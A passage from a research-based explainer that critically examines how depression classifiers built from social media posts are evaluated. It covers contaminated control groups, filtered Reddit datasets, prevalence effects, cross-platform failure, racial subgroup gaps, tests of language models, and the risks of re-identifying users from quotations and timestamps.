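All of this assumes that errors are random within each group. Depressed people among the controls must write like the correctly labelled depressed users, and users wrongly labelled as depressed must write like the healthy controls. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) states the condition formally: the two groups may contain different proportions of depressed and healthy people, but the features of depressed people must have the same distribution in both groups, as must those of healthy people.

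Self-reported diagnoses probably violate it. Users enter the labelled group by talking openly about their depression, so the depressed people left among the controls are those who don't. In the extreme case, the classifier recognises only open talk and gives silent depressed people the same scores as healthy people. Contamination would then not lower its AUC on the dataset at all. A team that measured an AUC of 0.90, assumed 10% contamination and applied the formula would "correct" the figure to 0.94, even though the classifier is useless for people like Ruth's brother.

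The formula can reveal this problem by giving an impossible answer. Wongkoblap and colleagues chose their controls at random from people who tweeted in the first week of June 2019, and acknowledged that some might be depressed without mentioning it. They report their best model's AUC as 0.93 in the results and 0.90 in the abstract. If 13% of the controls were depressed, as in the US survey, and 5% of the self-reports were wrong or out of date, the true AUC would have to be 1.02 based on the first figure, which is impossible, or 0.99 based on the second, which is hard to believe. Either far fewer of the controls were depressed, or the hidden cases wrote differently from the declared ones. The second explanation is plausible because one of the tweets the model weighted most heavily was about struggling with depression and anxiety.

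Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan prove in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* that, for a broad class of label errors that depend on the individual, a method that learns the best ranking from faulty labels will also learn the best true ranking, given enough data. The proof doesn't establish how far a team's measured AUC is from the true one. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (2026), which estimates the best AUC any classifier could reach, lists arbitrary errors that depend on the individual among the cases its method does not cover.

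### How strict filters make a classifier look better

Researchers can reduce contamination by removing every control who has ever mentioned mental health. This excludes some depressed people, but it also excludes the healthy people whom a classifier is most likely to flag, such as nurses, psychology students, worried friends and people who use the word "depressing" casually.

Suppose a study has 1,000 healthy controls, 300 of whom sometimes mention mental health. The classifier wrongly flags 72 of those 300 and 28 of the other 700, so its specificity is 90%. Removing the 300 leaves 28 false alarms among 700 people, which raises the measured specificity to 96%. The classifier hasn't changed, and it performs no better on the public, which still includes healthy people who mention mental health, such as nurses.

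The filter also favours people who write little or stick to a few subjects. Users in RSDD, a widely used Reddit dataset that applies this filter, have an average of 969 posts each. Someone who uses a forbidden word in one post out of 500 has about a 14% chance of writing that many posts without using one.

Contamination that follows the formula makes a classifier look worse than it is, while filtering makes it look better than it is. Both can affect the same control group, and there is no reason to expect the two biases to cancel out.

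### RSDD, SMHD and MindSET

Three large Reddit datasets use this kind of filter. *Depression and Self-Harm Risk Assessment in Online Forums* (Yates, Cohan and Goharian, 2017) introduced RSDD. *SMHD* (Cohan, Soldaini and colleagues, 2018) extended the approach to nine conditions, and *MindSET* (Mankarious, Zirikly and colleagues, 2025) is a newer version built from posts from 2018 to 2024.

| | RSDD | SMHD | MindSET |
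|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions | Depression | Nine | Seven |
| Labelled users | 9,210 | 20,406 | 49,944 |
| Controls | 107,274 | 335,952 | 170,611 |
| Number of posts | Within 10% of the labelled user's | Between half and twice the labelled user's | Within a set range |
| Shared interests | The 12 users with the most similar choice of forums | At least one forum in common | No such match reported |

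RSDD has the most closely matched controls. For each labelled user, Yates and colleagues calculated the share of the user's posts in each of Reddit's topic forums, then chose the 12 candidates whose shares were most similar. Ruth's controls would be other people who post mostly about football and vegetables. This stops a classifier from succeeding merely because depressed users prefer certain forums.

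All three teams also deleted labelled users' posts that mentioned mental health, but they usually removed controls who had written such posts altogether. Cohan and colleagues found that labelled users were more likely than controls to use the mental-health terms the teams filtered out in almost any forum, even one about politics. The final data no longer contain those terms, but the controls are still people who never used them.

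The filter removes many potential controls. Cohan and colleagues wanted nine controls for each labelled user but could not find them for 16,542 of 36,948 people, or 45%. They released those users separately, for research that compares conditions with one another. Mankarious and colleagues used a longer list of mental-health forums and found only four or five controls per labelled user, even after lowering the minimum number of posts from 50 to 35. Their final dataset has 3.4 distinct controls per labelled user, though other differences in how the two teams collected data may also have lowered the number.

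The controls who remain may also be unusual. MindSET's controls average 51 words per post, against 76 for users labelled as depressed. The filter could be one cause, since longer posts are more likely to contain a forbidden word. The depression group also scored almost one standard deviation below the controls on a standard measure of formal, analytical writing, but the groups differed by only a tenth of a standard deviation in their use of words about sadness. Removing posts about mental health probably also removed many sad words. The remaining difference is largely between personal and impersonal writing, and many healthy people write personally.

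Mankarious and colleagues report that classifiers do better on MindSET than on SMHD. With the same model settings and sample size, the F1 score for depression, which combines precision and recall, was 76 out of 100 on MindSET and 70 on SMHD. They attribute the difference to the size and cleanliness of their data. But the two scores come from different test users, so MindSET may contain groups that are easier to tell apart. Testing both classifiers on the same clinically assessed people would show whether training on MindSET produces a better one.

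Researchers still use these control groups to define what is normal. Anikejeva and Sirts (2026), in *Exploring Profiles of Cognitive Distortions Associated with Mental Health Disorders*, searched SMHD for phrases associated with distorted thinking, such as all-or-nothing judgements. They used the controls' posts to set the threshold for counting a post as "distorted". By this standard, 44.5% of posts in the diagnosed groups were distorted, compared with 28.5% of controls' posts. The control figure hardly changed across 30 separate subsets of controls, which rules out an unlucky sample. But all 30 subsets came from the same filtered pool, so the filter may still have affected the figure.

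### Remedies and what they cost

Matching removes differences that a team knows about. In *CLPsych 2015 Shared Task*, Coppersmith, Dredze and colleagues (2015) used software to estimate each Twitter user's age and gender, and paired every labelled user with a similar control. The control group in this dataset, which Harrigian and Dredze later examined, still contained an unusual number of daily horoscopes. Matching can also increase contamination. In the US survey, 19.0% of women aged 20 to 39 had a high depression score, compared with 13.1% of everyone. If most of the labelled users are young women, a matched control group will probably contain more depressed people than a random one. And if a team matches on something that depression itself changes, such as how often people post, it removes part of the difference it wanted to detect.

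Removing posts about mental health works best when a team applies the same rule to everyone. In SMHD, excluding every control who had used the abbreviation "ADD" (attention deficit disorder) would have left almost nobody, because it looks like the ordinary verb "add". Cohan and colleagues instead deleted the posts that contained it from both groups and kept the people. Treating all mental-health terms this way would keep nurses and worried friends in the control group, but also more people who are depressed. Deleting the posts would discard the most direct evidence of illness, and no list of terms is complete.

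Another approach, positive-unlabelled learning, does not assume that the controls are healthy. The team labels people it believes have depression, treats the remaining users as a mixture of people with and without it, and tries to estimate how many of them are depressed. Suppose 4% of labelled users write in some distinctive way, but only 0.4% of unlabelled users do. If depressed people in both groups write alike, at most 10% of the unlabelled users can be depressed, because a larger share would have produced more of that writing. The share is exactly 10% only if nobody without depression writes that way. The method also fails badly if the team has removed every control who writes like the labelled users, because the estimate then falls towards zero whether or not the remaining controls are well.

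Jain and colleagues tested such corrections on twelve general-purpose datasets, none of them about mental health. Corrections that used the true shares worked very well, and those that used estimated shares did nearly as well overall. One exception was a set of bank records, where the uncorrected AUC was off by 0.04. Correction with the true shares reduced the error to 0.007, but correction with estimated shares increased it to about 0.1. Jain and colleagues recommend publishing the corrected figure alongside the uncorrected one.

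A team can also measure contamination directly by screening some of its controls. If 200 of them fill in a questionnaire and 26 score above the cut-off, about 13% of the group is probably depressed, give or take five percentage points. The estimate will be wrong if depressed people are less likely to reply, and the questionnaire will also misclassify some people. Screening is easier in projects built on data donation, because their participants have already agreed to answer questions.

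Even good estimates of the shares of wrong labels and contamination may leave the true AUC very uncertain. In the earlier example, a team's interviews showed that about 40% of its depression labels were wrong for current illness. If the team also finds 13% contamination and observes an AUC of 0.70, the formula gives a true AUC of 0.93. But sampling error in the two shares alone allows anything from about 0.86 to the maximum of 1, so better labels would help this team more than a better correction.

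Screening every control makes the correction unnecessary, but it is slow and creates a different bias. The 55 healthy volunteers in the study by Ernala and colleagues had passed a clinical check for mental illness in general. A classifier that can tell depressed patients from such volunteers may still confuse depression with anxiety, grief or exhaustion, which are common among the people it would label in practice.

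Since no control group is free of these problems, a team can test its classifier against two groups, one strictly filtered and one chosen at random from users of similar age and activity. If specificity is 96% with the first and 83% with the second, the gap shows how much the result depends on the choice of controls. The apparent false alarms in the random group still need checking, because some of those people will be ill.

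### Ill people in the "healthy" group

In 2013–2014, within the period RSDD's posts cover (2006 to 2016), 8.2% of Americans aged 12 and over had a high depression score. At the same rate, about 8,800 of RSDD's controls would have been depressed, nearly as many as the 9,210 users labelled as depressed. The filter should have removed some of them, and Reddit's users are not a cross-section of Americans, but the number of depressed controls is unlikely to be small.

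Undiagnosed people in the comparison group disclosed nothing and did not agree to take part, yet the dataset may contain signs that they have an untreated illness. Anyone who takes the label "control" literally can miss those signs. Training makes this worse because the algorithm treats a high score for such a person as an error and adjusts the classifier to score similar people lower.

A list of false alarms is therefore sensitive information, although researchers often treat it as a record of the software's errors. In the example of 1,000 controls, 80 of the 170 people on that list are depressed, and the team cannot tell which ones. Before testing, the team should decide who may see individual controls' scores and how long to keep them. It is harder to decide whether the team also owes those people help when nobody has asked them to take part. Researchers can at least describe their controls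 as "users with no reported diagnosis" instead of "healthy users".

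## Testing how often the labels are right

Suppose a classifier has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and its makers test it on 1,000 users, half of whom are depressed. It flags 400 of the 500 depressed users and 50 of the 500 others, so about 89% of the people it flags are depressed. A charity then runs it on 10,000 users, of whom 5% are depressed. The classifier again flags 400 of the 500 depressed users, but it also flags 950 of the 9,500 others, so about 30% of the people it flags are depressed.

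The classifier is no worse than before. The second group has 19 people without depression for every one who has it, so a 10% error rate among the many produces more flags than an 80% success rate among the few. The general formula is

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)].

| Share of 10,000 users who are depressed | Flagged correctly | Flagged wrongly | Positive predictive value |
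|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,000 | 500 | 89% |
| 13% | 1,040 | 870 | 54% |
| 5% | 400 | 950 | 30% |
| 1% | 80 | 990 | 7% |

The 13% row matches the share of Americans with a high PHQ-9 score in the national survey by Brody and Hughes. At 5% prevalence, a team that wanted four out of five flags to be right, without losing sensitivity, could have at most 100 false alarms among the 9,500 healthy users, which would require a specificity of about 99%.

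Test sets are often split half and half, because a classifier learns more easily from equal groups. Aguirre, Harrigian and Dredze (2021) used two such sets in *Gender and Racial Fairness in Depression Research using Social Media*, one with 475 depressed Twitter users and 475 controls and the other with 1,400 of each. They put the real rate of depression at about one in ten and warned that anyone using such a classifier may need to adjust for the difference.

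The adjustment can be large for an individual. Suppose Ruth's brother scores 0.71 and that, in a dataset where half the people are depressed, 71% of those with his score are depressed. If he comes from a population in which 5% are depressed, and nothing else differs, his chance of being depressed is about 11%.

### Why a score against self-reports tells even less

These calculations all depend on knowing who is depressed. If the labels come from self-reported diagnoses, a sensitivity of 80% means that the classifier flagged 80% of the users who had announced a diagnosis. The formula then gives the right answer about depression only if depressed people who have not announced a diagnosis are equally easy to detect.

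Suppose the classifier flags 80% of depressed users who have disclosed a diagnosis but only 30% of those who haven't. Of the 500 depressed users in the charity's group, 50 have disclosed a diagnosis and 450 have not, so the classifier finds 40 + 135 = 175 of them. Its sensitivity in this group is 35%, although the published figure would still be 80%. With the same 950 false alarms, 16% of its flags are right.

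The 30% in this example is invented, and a team that has only self-reports cannot measure the real figure, because it doesn't know which users have the condition but haven't said so. The 30% could be optimistic, because the classifiers that Ernala and colleagues trained on self-reports did no better than chance on clinically assessed people.

Many researchers also test their methods on the same few datasets. *Datasets for Depression Modeling in Social Media* (2025) surveyed 310 papers published between 2019 and 2024 and found that most used data from the LT-EDI workshop, eRisk or the CLPsych 2015 competition. Organisers released these datasets for contests, and researchers kept using them afterwards. Shared data let researchers compare methods fairly, but even when hundreds of papers report similar results, those results may hold only for the same users and labelling rules.

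### What happens on somebody else's data

A basic check is to train a classifier on one dataset and test it on another. Harrigian, Aguirre and Dredze (2020) did this for depression across several platforms in *Do Models of Mental Health Based on Social Media Data Generalize?* They found a "substantial loss" of performance when a classifier moved from one platform to another. They also found several confounds (differences between the groups that are unrelated to illness) that could lead researchers to overestimate their results. The project's code repository, *emnlp 2020 mental health generalization*, lists five datasets that the team tested or planned to test. Two are from Twitter (CLPsych 2015 and a larger collection that overlaps with it) and three are from Reddit (RSDD, SMHD and Topic-Restricted Text).

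*Improving the Generalizability of Depression Detection by Leveraging Clinical Questionnaires* (Nguyen, Yates and colleagues, 2022) lists the factors that Harrigian and colleagues investigated. Datasets differ in size and in their ratio of depressed users to controls. Their posts may come from different years, so a classifier learns the news and slang of one period. Time also passes between training a classifier and using it. The last factor is self-disclosure bias, the tendency of people who announce a diagnosis to differ from people who don't in ways unrelated to depression.

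Nguyen and colleagues then showed that a classifier can fail on other data from the same platform. They used three Reddit datasets. In Topic-Restricted Text, the "depressed" users are members of a depression forum and the controls come from a general question-and-answer forum. RSDD and a 2018 eRisk collection rely on self-reported diagnoses instead. The team trained several classifiers on Topic-Restricted Text and tested them on all three datasets.

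| Classifier trained on Topic-Restricted Text | AUC on the same dataset | AUC on eRisk | AUC on RSDD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| Restricted to nine symptom scores | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Nine symptom scores and one free score | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.59 |

The unrestricted classifier used BERT, a neural network pretrained on general text, and could rely on anything in a user's posts. The second could use only nine numbers per post, one for each symptom in the PHQ-9, such as poor sleep or low mood. It did worse than the unrestricted classifier on the first dataset, the source of its training data, but much better on RSDD. The third had the same nine numbers plus a tenth, which training could set to whatever improved its predictions. The tenth number raised the AUC by 0.03 on the first dataset and lowered it by 0.19 on RSDD, so it mostly captured a peculiarity of the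 first dataset.

A classifier can also have a good AUC but label people badly. The unrestricted classifier still ranked eRisk's users fairly well, with an AUC of 0.84, but its F1 score fell from 0.82 to 0.15. About one eRisk user in eight is depressed, so flagging everybody would give an F1 of roughly 0.22. A classifier that ranks people this well can score below that only by missing most of the depressed users, so its threshold no longer suited the people it was labelling.

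Newer work shows the same pattern across platforms, though with weaker labels. In *Cross-Platform Generalisation Failure in Mental Health Natural Language Processing*, Pall and Yadav (2026) trained four classifiers on 35,556 posts from a public collection, labelled as normal, depression, anxiety or stress. Three of the classifiers had not already seen the Reddit test data. Their AUC was at least 0.98 on other posts from the collection, but 0.64 to 0.69 on Reddit comments and about 0.60 on tweets.

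Part of that fall comes from the labels rather than the change of platform. The Reddit and Twitter posts were originally labelled for emotions, and the researchers changed sadness to "depression", fear to "anxiety" and anger to "stress". A classifier that correctly found no disorder in an angry comment about a referee would therefore be marked wrong. The training posts were also much longer, averaging 118 words against 14 on Reddit and 19 on Twitter. The study is good evidence that a classifier scoring 0.98 on one dataset can be useless on another, but it is a poor measure of how much accuracy a depression classifier loses when used on a different platform.

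Pall and Yadav also measured calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 70% of the predictions made with 70% confidence should be correct. The average gap between confidence and correctness was about 6 percentage points on the original collection, but grew to around 20 points on Reddit and 50 on Twitter. Rescaling the model's outputs with a single number, chosen on a small labelled sample from the new platform, removed most of this error. It barely changed the AUC, because it lowers the model's confidence without making it better at telling people apart.

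Further training on the same small samples, 625 Reddit comments and 286 tweets, raised the AUC by an average of 0.22. A few hundred labelled examples from a new platform may therefore help a team moving to it more than any adjustment to the old model. In this case, though, the classifiers may have learned what the converted labels meant as well as how people write on Reddit.

It is harder to test whether a classifier stays accurate over time than whether it works on another platform. *The Problem of Semantic Shift in Longitudinal Monitoring of Social Media* (2022) notes that researchers often train a classifier on a small labelled sample and then apply it to new people year after year, but have seldom validated it for that use. To do so, they would need to know who was depressed in each of those years, and hardly anyone has such data.

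### Tests against medical records and questionnaires

Some researchers have avoided self-reports by asking people for both their posts and their health information. In the best-known example, a Facebook study, Eichstaedt and colleagues (2018) took depression diagnoses from medical records. *Natural Language Response Formats for Assessing Depression and Worry*, a later psychology paper, reports the study's AUC as 0.72 among 683 people and gives 0.70 as a usual threshold for "sufficient" discrimination. The research group's announcement, quoted in *Social Impact of Psychological Research on Well-Being Shared in Social Media*, put the AUC at 0.69 and called the method a "(rough) screening technology".

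"Rough" is a fair description of a classifier with an AUC of 0.72. If the scores of depressed people and of everyone else follow bell curves of equal width, its sensitivity is about 32% when its specificity is 90%. Among the charity's 10,000 users, it would flag about 160 of the 500 depressed people and 950 others, so roughly one flag in seven would be right. On the same assumption, the classifier in the opening example has an AUC of about 0.93. Many papers report AUCs like that when they test against self-reports, far higher than the 0.72 measured here against records.

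*Evaluating the predictability of medical conditions from social media posts* made a similar link for 999 consenting patients and about 20 million words of their Facebook posts. For 18 of 21 disease categories, adding the language of the posts improved on predictions from demographics alone, and depression was among the conditions where it helped most. Many studies omit this comparison with demographics, which can change how informative the posts appear. In *Head versus heart*, a study of loneliness and depression, Facebook language predicted people's depression scores with a correlation of 0.31, but the correlation was 0.25 for age and gender alone and 0.32 for all three together. Adding the posts therefore raised the variation explained from about 6% to 10%.

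Results look better when the patients are more severely ill. *Identifying signals associated with psychiatric illness* compared Facebook data from healthy volunteers with data from people who had clinically confirmed schizophrenia-spectrum or mood disorders and later needed hospital treatment. Its classifiers could distinguish the groups more than a year before the first admission. But the researchers wrote that Facebook alone "is not meant to diagnose psychiatric conditions" and compared it to an X-ray that a clinician reads alongside other information. It is also easier to distinguish people ill enough to be hospitalized from healthy volunteers than to distinguish people with moderate depression from people who are tired.

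For Twitter, the strongest reason for doubt comes from Kelley, Ní Mhaonaigh and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning of language use on Twitter reveals weak and non-specific predictions*. They recruited 1,006 people who shared their tweets and completed questionnaires on depression and eight other aspects of mental health. They trained a model on 70% of the participants to predict the severity of depression, then tested it on the other 30%. It predicted depression only modestly. They also compared its predictions with the same people's scores for the other eight conditions, which studies with a single diagnosis and a control group cannot do. The predictions were not specific to depression, so someone with social anxiety or an eating disorder could be labelled "depressed".

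These findings are compatible with the many reports that depressed people write differently, because an average difference can be real but too small to show whether a particular person is ill. In *Using language in social media posts to study the network dynamics* (Kelley and Gillan, 2022), eight of nine text features were associated with current depression severity among 946 Twitter users. But in a sample of that size, a correlation of about 0.07 is enough to be statistically significant by the usual test, and it explains less than 0.5% of the variation between people.

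### Whom the classifiers miss and whom they wrongly flag

Because an overall score is an average, the labels can be much worse for one group than the score suggests. Aguirre and colleagues trained depression classifiers on their two Twitter datasets and calculated the F1 score separately by gender and race. So few users belonged to ethnic minorities that the researchers had to combine Black, Asian and Hispanic people into one group. In the smaller dataset, the score was 0.77 for White women and 0.41 for women of colour. In the larger one, the score was highest for women of colour, at 0.91, but it was only 0.45 for men of colour, compared with 0.83 for White men.

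Women of colour came last in one dataset and first in the other, which suggests that the exact figures depend on a small number of people. The smaller dataset's training portion contained no Hispanic men. The team also used software to infer each user's race and gender from their tweets, and it was a little over 80% accurate before they discarded the uncertain cases. The study shows convincingly that an average can hide very poor performance for some groups, but it doesn't establish which group fares worst in general.

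More data would help, though perhaps not enough. When Aguirre and colleagues trained a classifier on equal numbers from each group, it still made more errors on people of colour. In the larger dataset, this raised the score for men of colour only slightly, from 0.45 to 0.48, and lowered the score for White women from 0.84 to 0.69. The gap narrowed mainly because the classifier got worse for everyone else. Matching the groups to national depression rates worked better, giving scores of about 0.55 for men of colour and 0.75 for White women.

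Some of the classifier's errors come from what people were tweeting about at the time. In *Qualitative Analysis of Depression Models by Demographics* (Aguirre and Dredze, 2021), the topics most concentrated among wrongly labelled users included Justin Bieber, One Direction and an awards show. In the larger dataset, wrongly labelled users accounted for 95% of the material about One Direction among men of colour, but only 2% among women of colour. African American English was also common among wrongly labelled users in the smaller dataset. Aguirre and Dredze suspected that the classifier had been trained on too few examples of it and was giving them too much weight.

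Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024), in *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*, avoided several of these weaknesses. They recruited 868 Americans, half of them Black and half White, with the two groups matched by age and gender. Participants reported their race, completed the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire and agreed to share their Facebook posts. The team trained one model on each group and measured how well each model's predictions correlated with people's depression scores.

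| Model trained on | Correlation among White participants | Correlation among Black participants |
|---|---|---|
| White participants' posts | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Black participants' posts | 0.20 | 0.13 |

The first model explained about 15% of the variation in depression among White participants and less than 2% among Black participants, a gap too large for chance. The usual remedy is to add people from the neglected group, but training on posts from a few hundred Black participants did not close the gap. White participants used "I", "me" and "my", one of the oldest markers in the field, more often the more depressed they were. Black participants used these words more overall, but at the same rate whatever their depression score. Expressions of worthlessness, self-criticism and not belonging were also linked to depression only among White participants.

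Rai and colleagues offered two explanations: depression may not show in Black people's language, or it may show in ways they did not measure, such as tone of voice. In *Do “Black individuals” really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, De Freitas (2024) objected to the emphasis on the first. He argued that Facebook posts are highly public, that many people hide their feelings there, and that prejudice gives Black users a further reason to show signs of mental illness only in private. His explanation seems more plausible than a lack of any markers, and the study cannot rule it out because it looked only at Facebook. Under either explanation, a classifier run on public posts would be likely to miss depression in Black users. De Choudhury, who did not carry out the study, told Science News (*Language models may miss signs of depression in Black people’s Facebook posts*) that there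 would be "profound public health implications" if such programs missed depression in a large part of the population.

Whether a marker of depression works also depends on the language. *Detecting depression of Chinese microblog users via text analysis* found that first-person singular pronouns, a marker used in English, contributed little to identifying depressed users on Weibo. The paper attributes this partly to grammar, because depressed users' comments often leave out the subject of the sentence. Chinese writers also use "I" to show closeness to the person they are addressing, so counting these pronouns on Weibo would not measure the same thing as it does in English.

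Even within one group, a classifier can miss depression because of what a person chooses to write about. *Depressive Symptoms Are Associated with Linguistic Features*, a study of young adults, found that symptoms were linked to language in people's stories about bad events in their lives, but not in their stories about good ones. If a depressed man posts only about football wins and his holidays, his posts may contain no signs of depression that a classifier can detect.

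False alarms are harder to study, because a researcher has to show that the flagged person is well. Comparing classifiers' population estimates with survey results can hint at them. Aguirre and colleagues describe an earlier project in which classifiers estimated that depression was more common among Black and Hispanic Twitter users than among White ones. One large US survey had found no difference, and another had found higher rates among White people. Without clinical assessments, nobody can tell whether the classifiers were wrongly flagging Black and Hispanic users or the surveys were missing illness among them.

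### Tests of general-purpose language models

Most of the classifiers described so far learned from labelled posts, and they are now outdated as a guide to what software can read in a text. General-purpose language models can follow sarcasm, quotation and context that could not be detected by counting pronouns. There is less evidence on whether these models label people correctly, and the tests from 2025 and 2026 compare their output with quite different things.

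| Test | What the models read | What their answers were scored against |
|---|---|---|
| Bolegave and Bhattacharya (2025) | 1,017 single posts | Symptoms that clinicians had marked in the same posts |
| *MENTALBENCH* (2026) | 24,750 invented cases | Diagnoses that follow from the DSM-5's rules |
| Manduru and Domeniconi (2026) | The Reddit histories of 169 users | The users' own answers to a questionnaire |

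For *A Gold Standard Dataset and Evaluation Framework for Depression Detection and Explanation* (Bolegave and Bhattacharya, 2025), licensed mental-health professionals highlighted the depressive passages in each post and chose symptoms from a list of 12. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet then had to explain the signs of depression in the same posts. The models' F1 scores for naming the right symptoms ranged from 0.55 to 0.63. Their explanations covered 45% to 62% of the passages the professionals had highlighted.

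A keyword search extracted the symptoms from each explanation, so some of the errors may come from the search rather than the models. The researchers also chose posts that showed distress, and more than half of them mentioned suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The test therefore cannot show how often a model would find depression in the posts of someone who is well, which was the main error in the charity's results.

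In this study, GPT-4.1 rated the models' explanations for coherence and accuracy and gave every model, including itself, at least 4.9 out of 5. Yet the explanations agreed only moderately with the professionals' choice of symptoms, a gap that should worry anyone who plans to rely on a model's reasoning. The ratings contribute nearly 0.3 to the study's combined quality score, which is about 0.7 for each model.

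*MENTALBENCH* (2026) distinguishes spotting symptoms from making a diagnosis, and argues that self-reported labels from social media are ill-suited to testing diagnosis. The researchers therefore worked with a psychiatrist to turn the DSM-5's criteria for 23 disorders into explicit rules, and had language models write cases to fit them. In some cases, two disorders fit the evidence equally well and the right answer names both. In others, one further fact, such as how long a symptom lasted, rules out one of them.

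The models did well when a case was written like a medical chart and noticeably worse when similar information was given in a patient's own fragmented, colloquial words. Their confidence was also poorly calibrated when two disorders shared symptoms. Real posts are more like the patients' words than the charts, and they usually leave out the facts needed to confirm a diagnosis. However, the cases are invented, and a model that handles them badly might do better with three years of somebody's comments.

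Manduru and Domeniconi came closest to the task of labelling a real person, and their model did only modestly better than random picks. But none of the three tests compares a model's label with a clinician's assessment of the person who wrote the posts. The models in the 2025 test have stronger successors, which may well identify symptoms better. A stronger model can correct errors of interpretation, such as taking a joke for a confession, but it cannot recover what a user never wrote. Low prevalence will also still lead to many false positives unless the model's specificity becomes very high. A team would have to measure whether the model still falls short for Black users, as the models of Rai and colleagues did, and that test is easy to skip when a method needs no training data.

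### Reading a published accuracy figure

A reader might see a claim in a paper or a sales brochure that a model "detects depression with 93% accuracy". Six checks show how reliable that figure is.

| Check | What to find out | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Reference label | Who decided which users were depressed, and how | "Ground truth" with no account of its source |
| Prevalence | The share of depressed people in the test and in the intended population | Equal groups, or accuracy as the only measure |
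| New people | Whether any test user's posts also appeared in training | A random split of posts instead of people |
| New platform | Results on data that another team collected elsewhere or later | Results from one dataset only |
| Subgroups | Sensitivity and specificity for each group, with the number of people | One figure for everyone |
| Calibration | How many of the people who scored about 0.7 had the condition | Scores presented as probabilities without a check |

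A reader who has the sensitivity and specificity can put a realistic prevalence into the formula at the start of this section. An AUC alone isn't enough, because it doesn't measure how many people the classifier flags at the threshold its operator will use.

The check on new people catches the easy mistake of putting one person's comments in both the training and test data. If a team randomly puts most of Ruth's 900 comments in the training data and the rest in the test data, the classifier can learn that someone who writes about both football and vegetable plots is "depressed". It will then label her remaining comments correctly without having learned anything about depression. Choosing the threshold or the model's settings on the test data also inflates the score. *Machine Learning Approaches for Mental Illness Detection on Social Media* (Cao, Dai and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 47 studies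 and found that about 17% had not properly separated the data for training, adjusting and testing their models. Only 28% had tuned their models properly, and poor tuning can make comparisons between new and older methods unfair.

The same review gives an idea of how often a figure will apply to people outside the study. Nearly two-thirds of the studies used Twitter, more than 90% used English, and about 80% did not sample at random from any defined population. Subgroup results need particular care because the number of people in each group shrinks quickly. If a test includes 20 depressed Black women and the classifier flags 16, its measured sensitivity is 80%, but the true figure could plausibly be from 58% to 92%.

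Many papers leave out the information needed for these checks. In their 2020 review, Chancellor and De Choudhury found that only 32 of 75 studies reported five basic items about their methods. A reader who cannot find the reference label or the make-up of the test group can ask the researchers for them. Until the researchers answer, the figure is best treated as a measure of how well the classifier reproduces one dataset's labels.

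## Protecting the identity of the people in the data

A label, right or wrong, can do Ruth little harm if nobody knows it is hers. Research teams usually try to hide people's identities by removing usernames. In the dataset, Ruth is "user 4817", listed with her 900 comments, the time of each one and the word "depressed".

Removing a Reddit user's name from her comments doesn't make them anonymous. Anyone who types one of her sentences into a search engine may find the original comment with her username above it. Her posting times can also lead to her account, because they form a pattern that probably no other account shares. The account doesn't show her real name, but her three years of comments contain many small facts about her life that could identify her. Researchers use the term re-identification for linking data stripped of names back to an account or a person.

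Small facts can combine to identify someone. Suppose Ruth's comments reveal that she lives in a town of 50,000 people. Half of them are women, and about 7% of those women are in her five-year age band, which leaves 1,750. If one in 100 of these teaches at a primary school, about 18 remain, and if one in 20 of those has a vegetable plot, about one remains. The real number could be higher, because teachers may be more likely than other people to garden, but a neighbour would need little more information to identify her.

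### Tracing quotations back to their authors

Quoting a post in a published paper can identify the person who wrote it, even if the researchers never release their data. *Don't quote me* (Ayers, Caputi and colleagues, 2018) reviewed articles from 2015 and 2016 in PubMed, an index of medical research, that had the word "Twitter" and at least one of "read", "coded" or "content" in the title or abstract. It found that 72% of the articles quoted at least one tweet, and that searching for the quoted words led to the person who wrote them 84% of the time. If the 84% is a share of the articles with quotations, about 60% of all the articles made at least one participant identifiable. In 21% of the articles, the researchers printed a username, so no search was necessary.

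The sample was not limited to mental health research, where quoting a tweet reveals more than its text. When a paper on depression quotes Ruth's comment about her tomatoes, readers also learn that the researchers counted the person who wrote it as depressed.

### How researchers relinked the CLPsych dataset

Someone with a whole dataset can match accounts as well as single sentences. The organisers of the CLPsych 2015 competition took more care than most before they released their Twitter data. According to *Ethical Research Protocols for Social Media Health Research* (Benton, Coppersmith and Dredze, 2017), they removed usernames, web links and most of the technical details attached to each tweet. They also gave each account a code and erased the list linking codes to accounts.

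In 2022, Harrigian and Dredze needed newer tweets from the same people to study whether old diagnoses still applied. The dataset's creators, who included Dredze, still had the original account identifiers and gave permission to use them, but no longer knew which code belonged to which account. Harrigian and Dredze downloaded tweets from the original accounts and added others from their university's archive of a 1% sample of Twitter. They looked for accounts that had posted at the same times as a coded user, then compared the text to confirm each match. This restored the link for 444 of the 477 depression accounts (93%) and 172 of the 872 controls (20%).

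Timestamps work well for matching accounts because unrelated accounts rarely share several of them. If two unrelated accounts each post 1,000 times in a year at random moments, recorded to the second, the chance that they share three or more timestamps is about five in a million. The chance is higher in practice because people post more at some hours than at others, but it is still tiny.

Most of the accounts that Harrigian and Dredze could not match had few tweets in the original data. Their owners had probably deleted them or posted too rarely to appear in the archive. The low match rate for controls is harder to explain, and the dataset's creators suspected a quirk in how they originally stored the data.

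The relinking was authorised, an ethics board had exempted the study, and the researchers restored the identifiers only temporarily. An outsider would have had less information, because the researchers had the original identifiers, which narrowed the search from all of Twitter to 1,349 accounts. But erasing the list of codes did not remove the information needed to rebuild it, and an outsider with a copy of the dataset could still have searched for the text of individual tweets, as Ayers and colleagues did with quotations.

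### What language models can find out from posts

Tracing a pseudonymous account to a person used to take a skilled investigator hours, which protected most people because few investigators had reason to spend that long on them. With language models, it now takes little effort.

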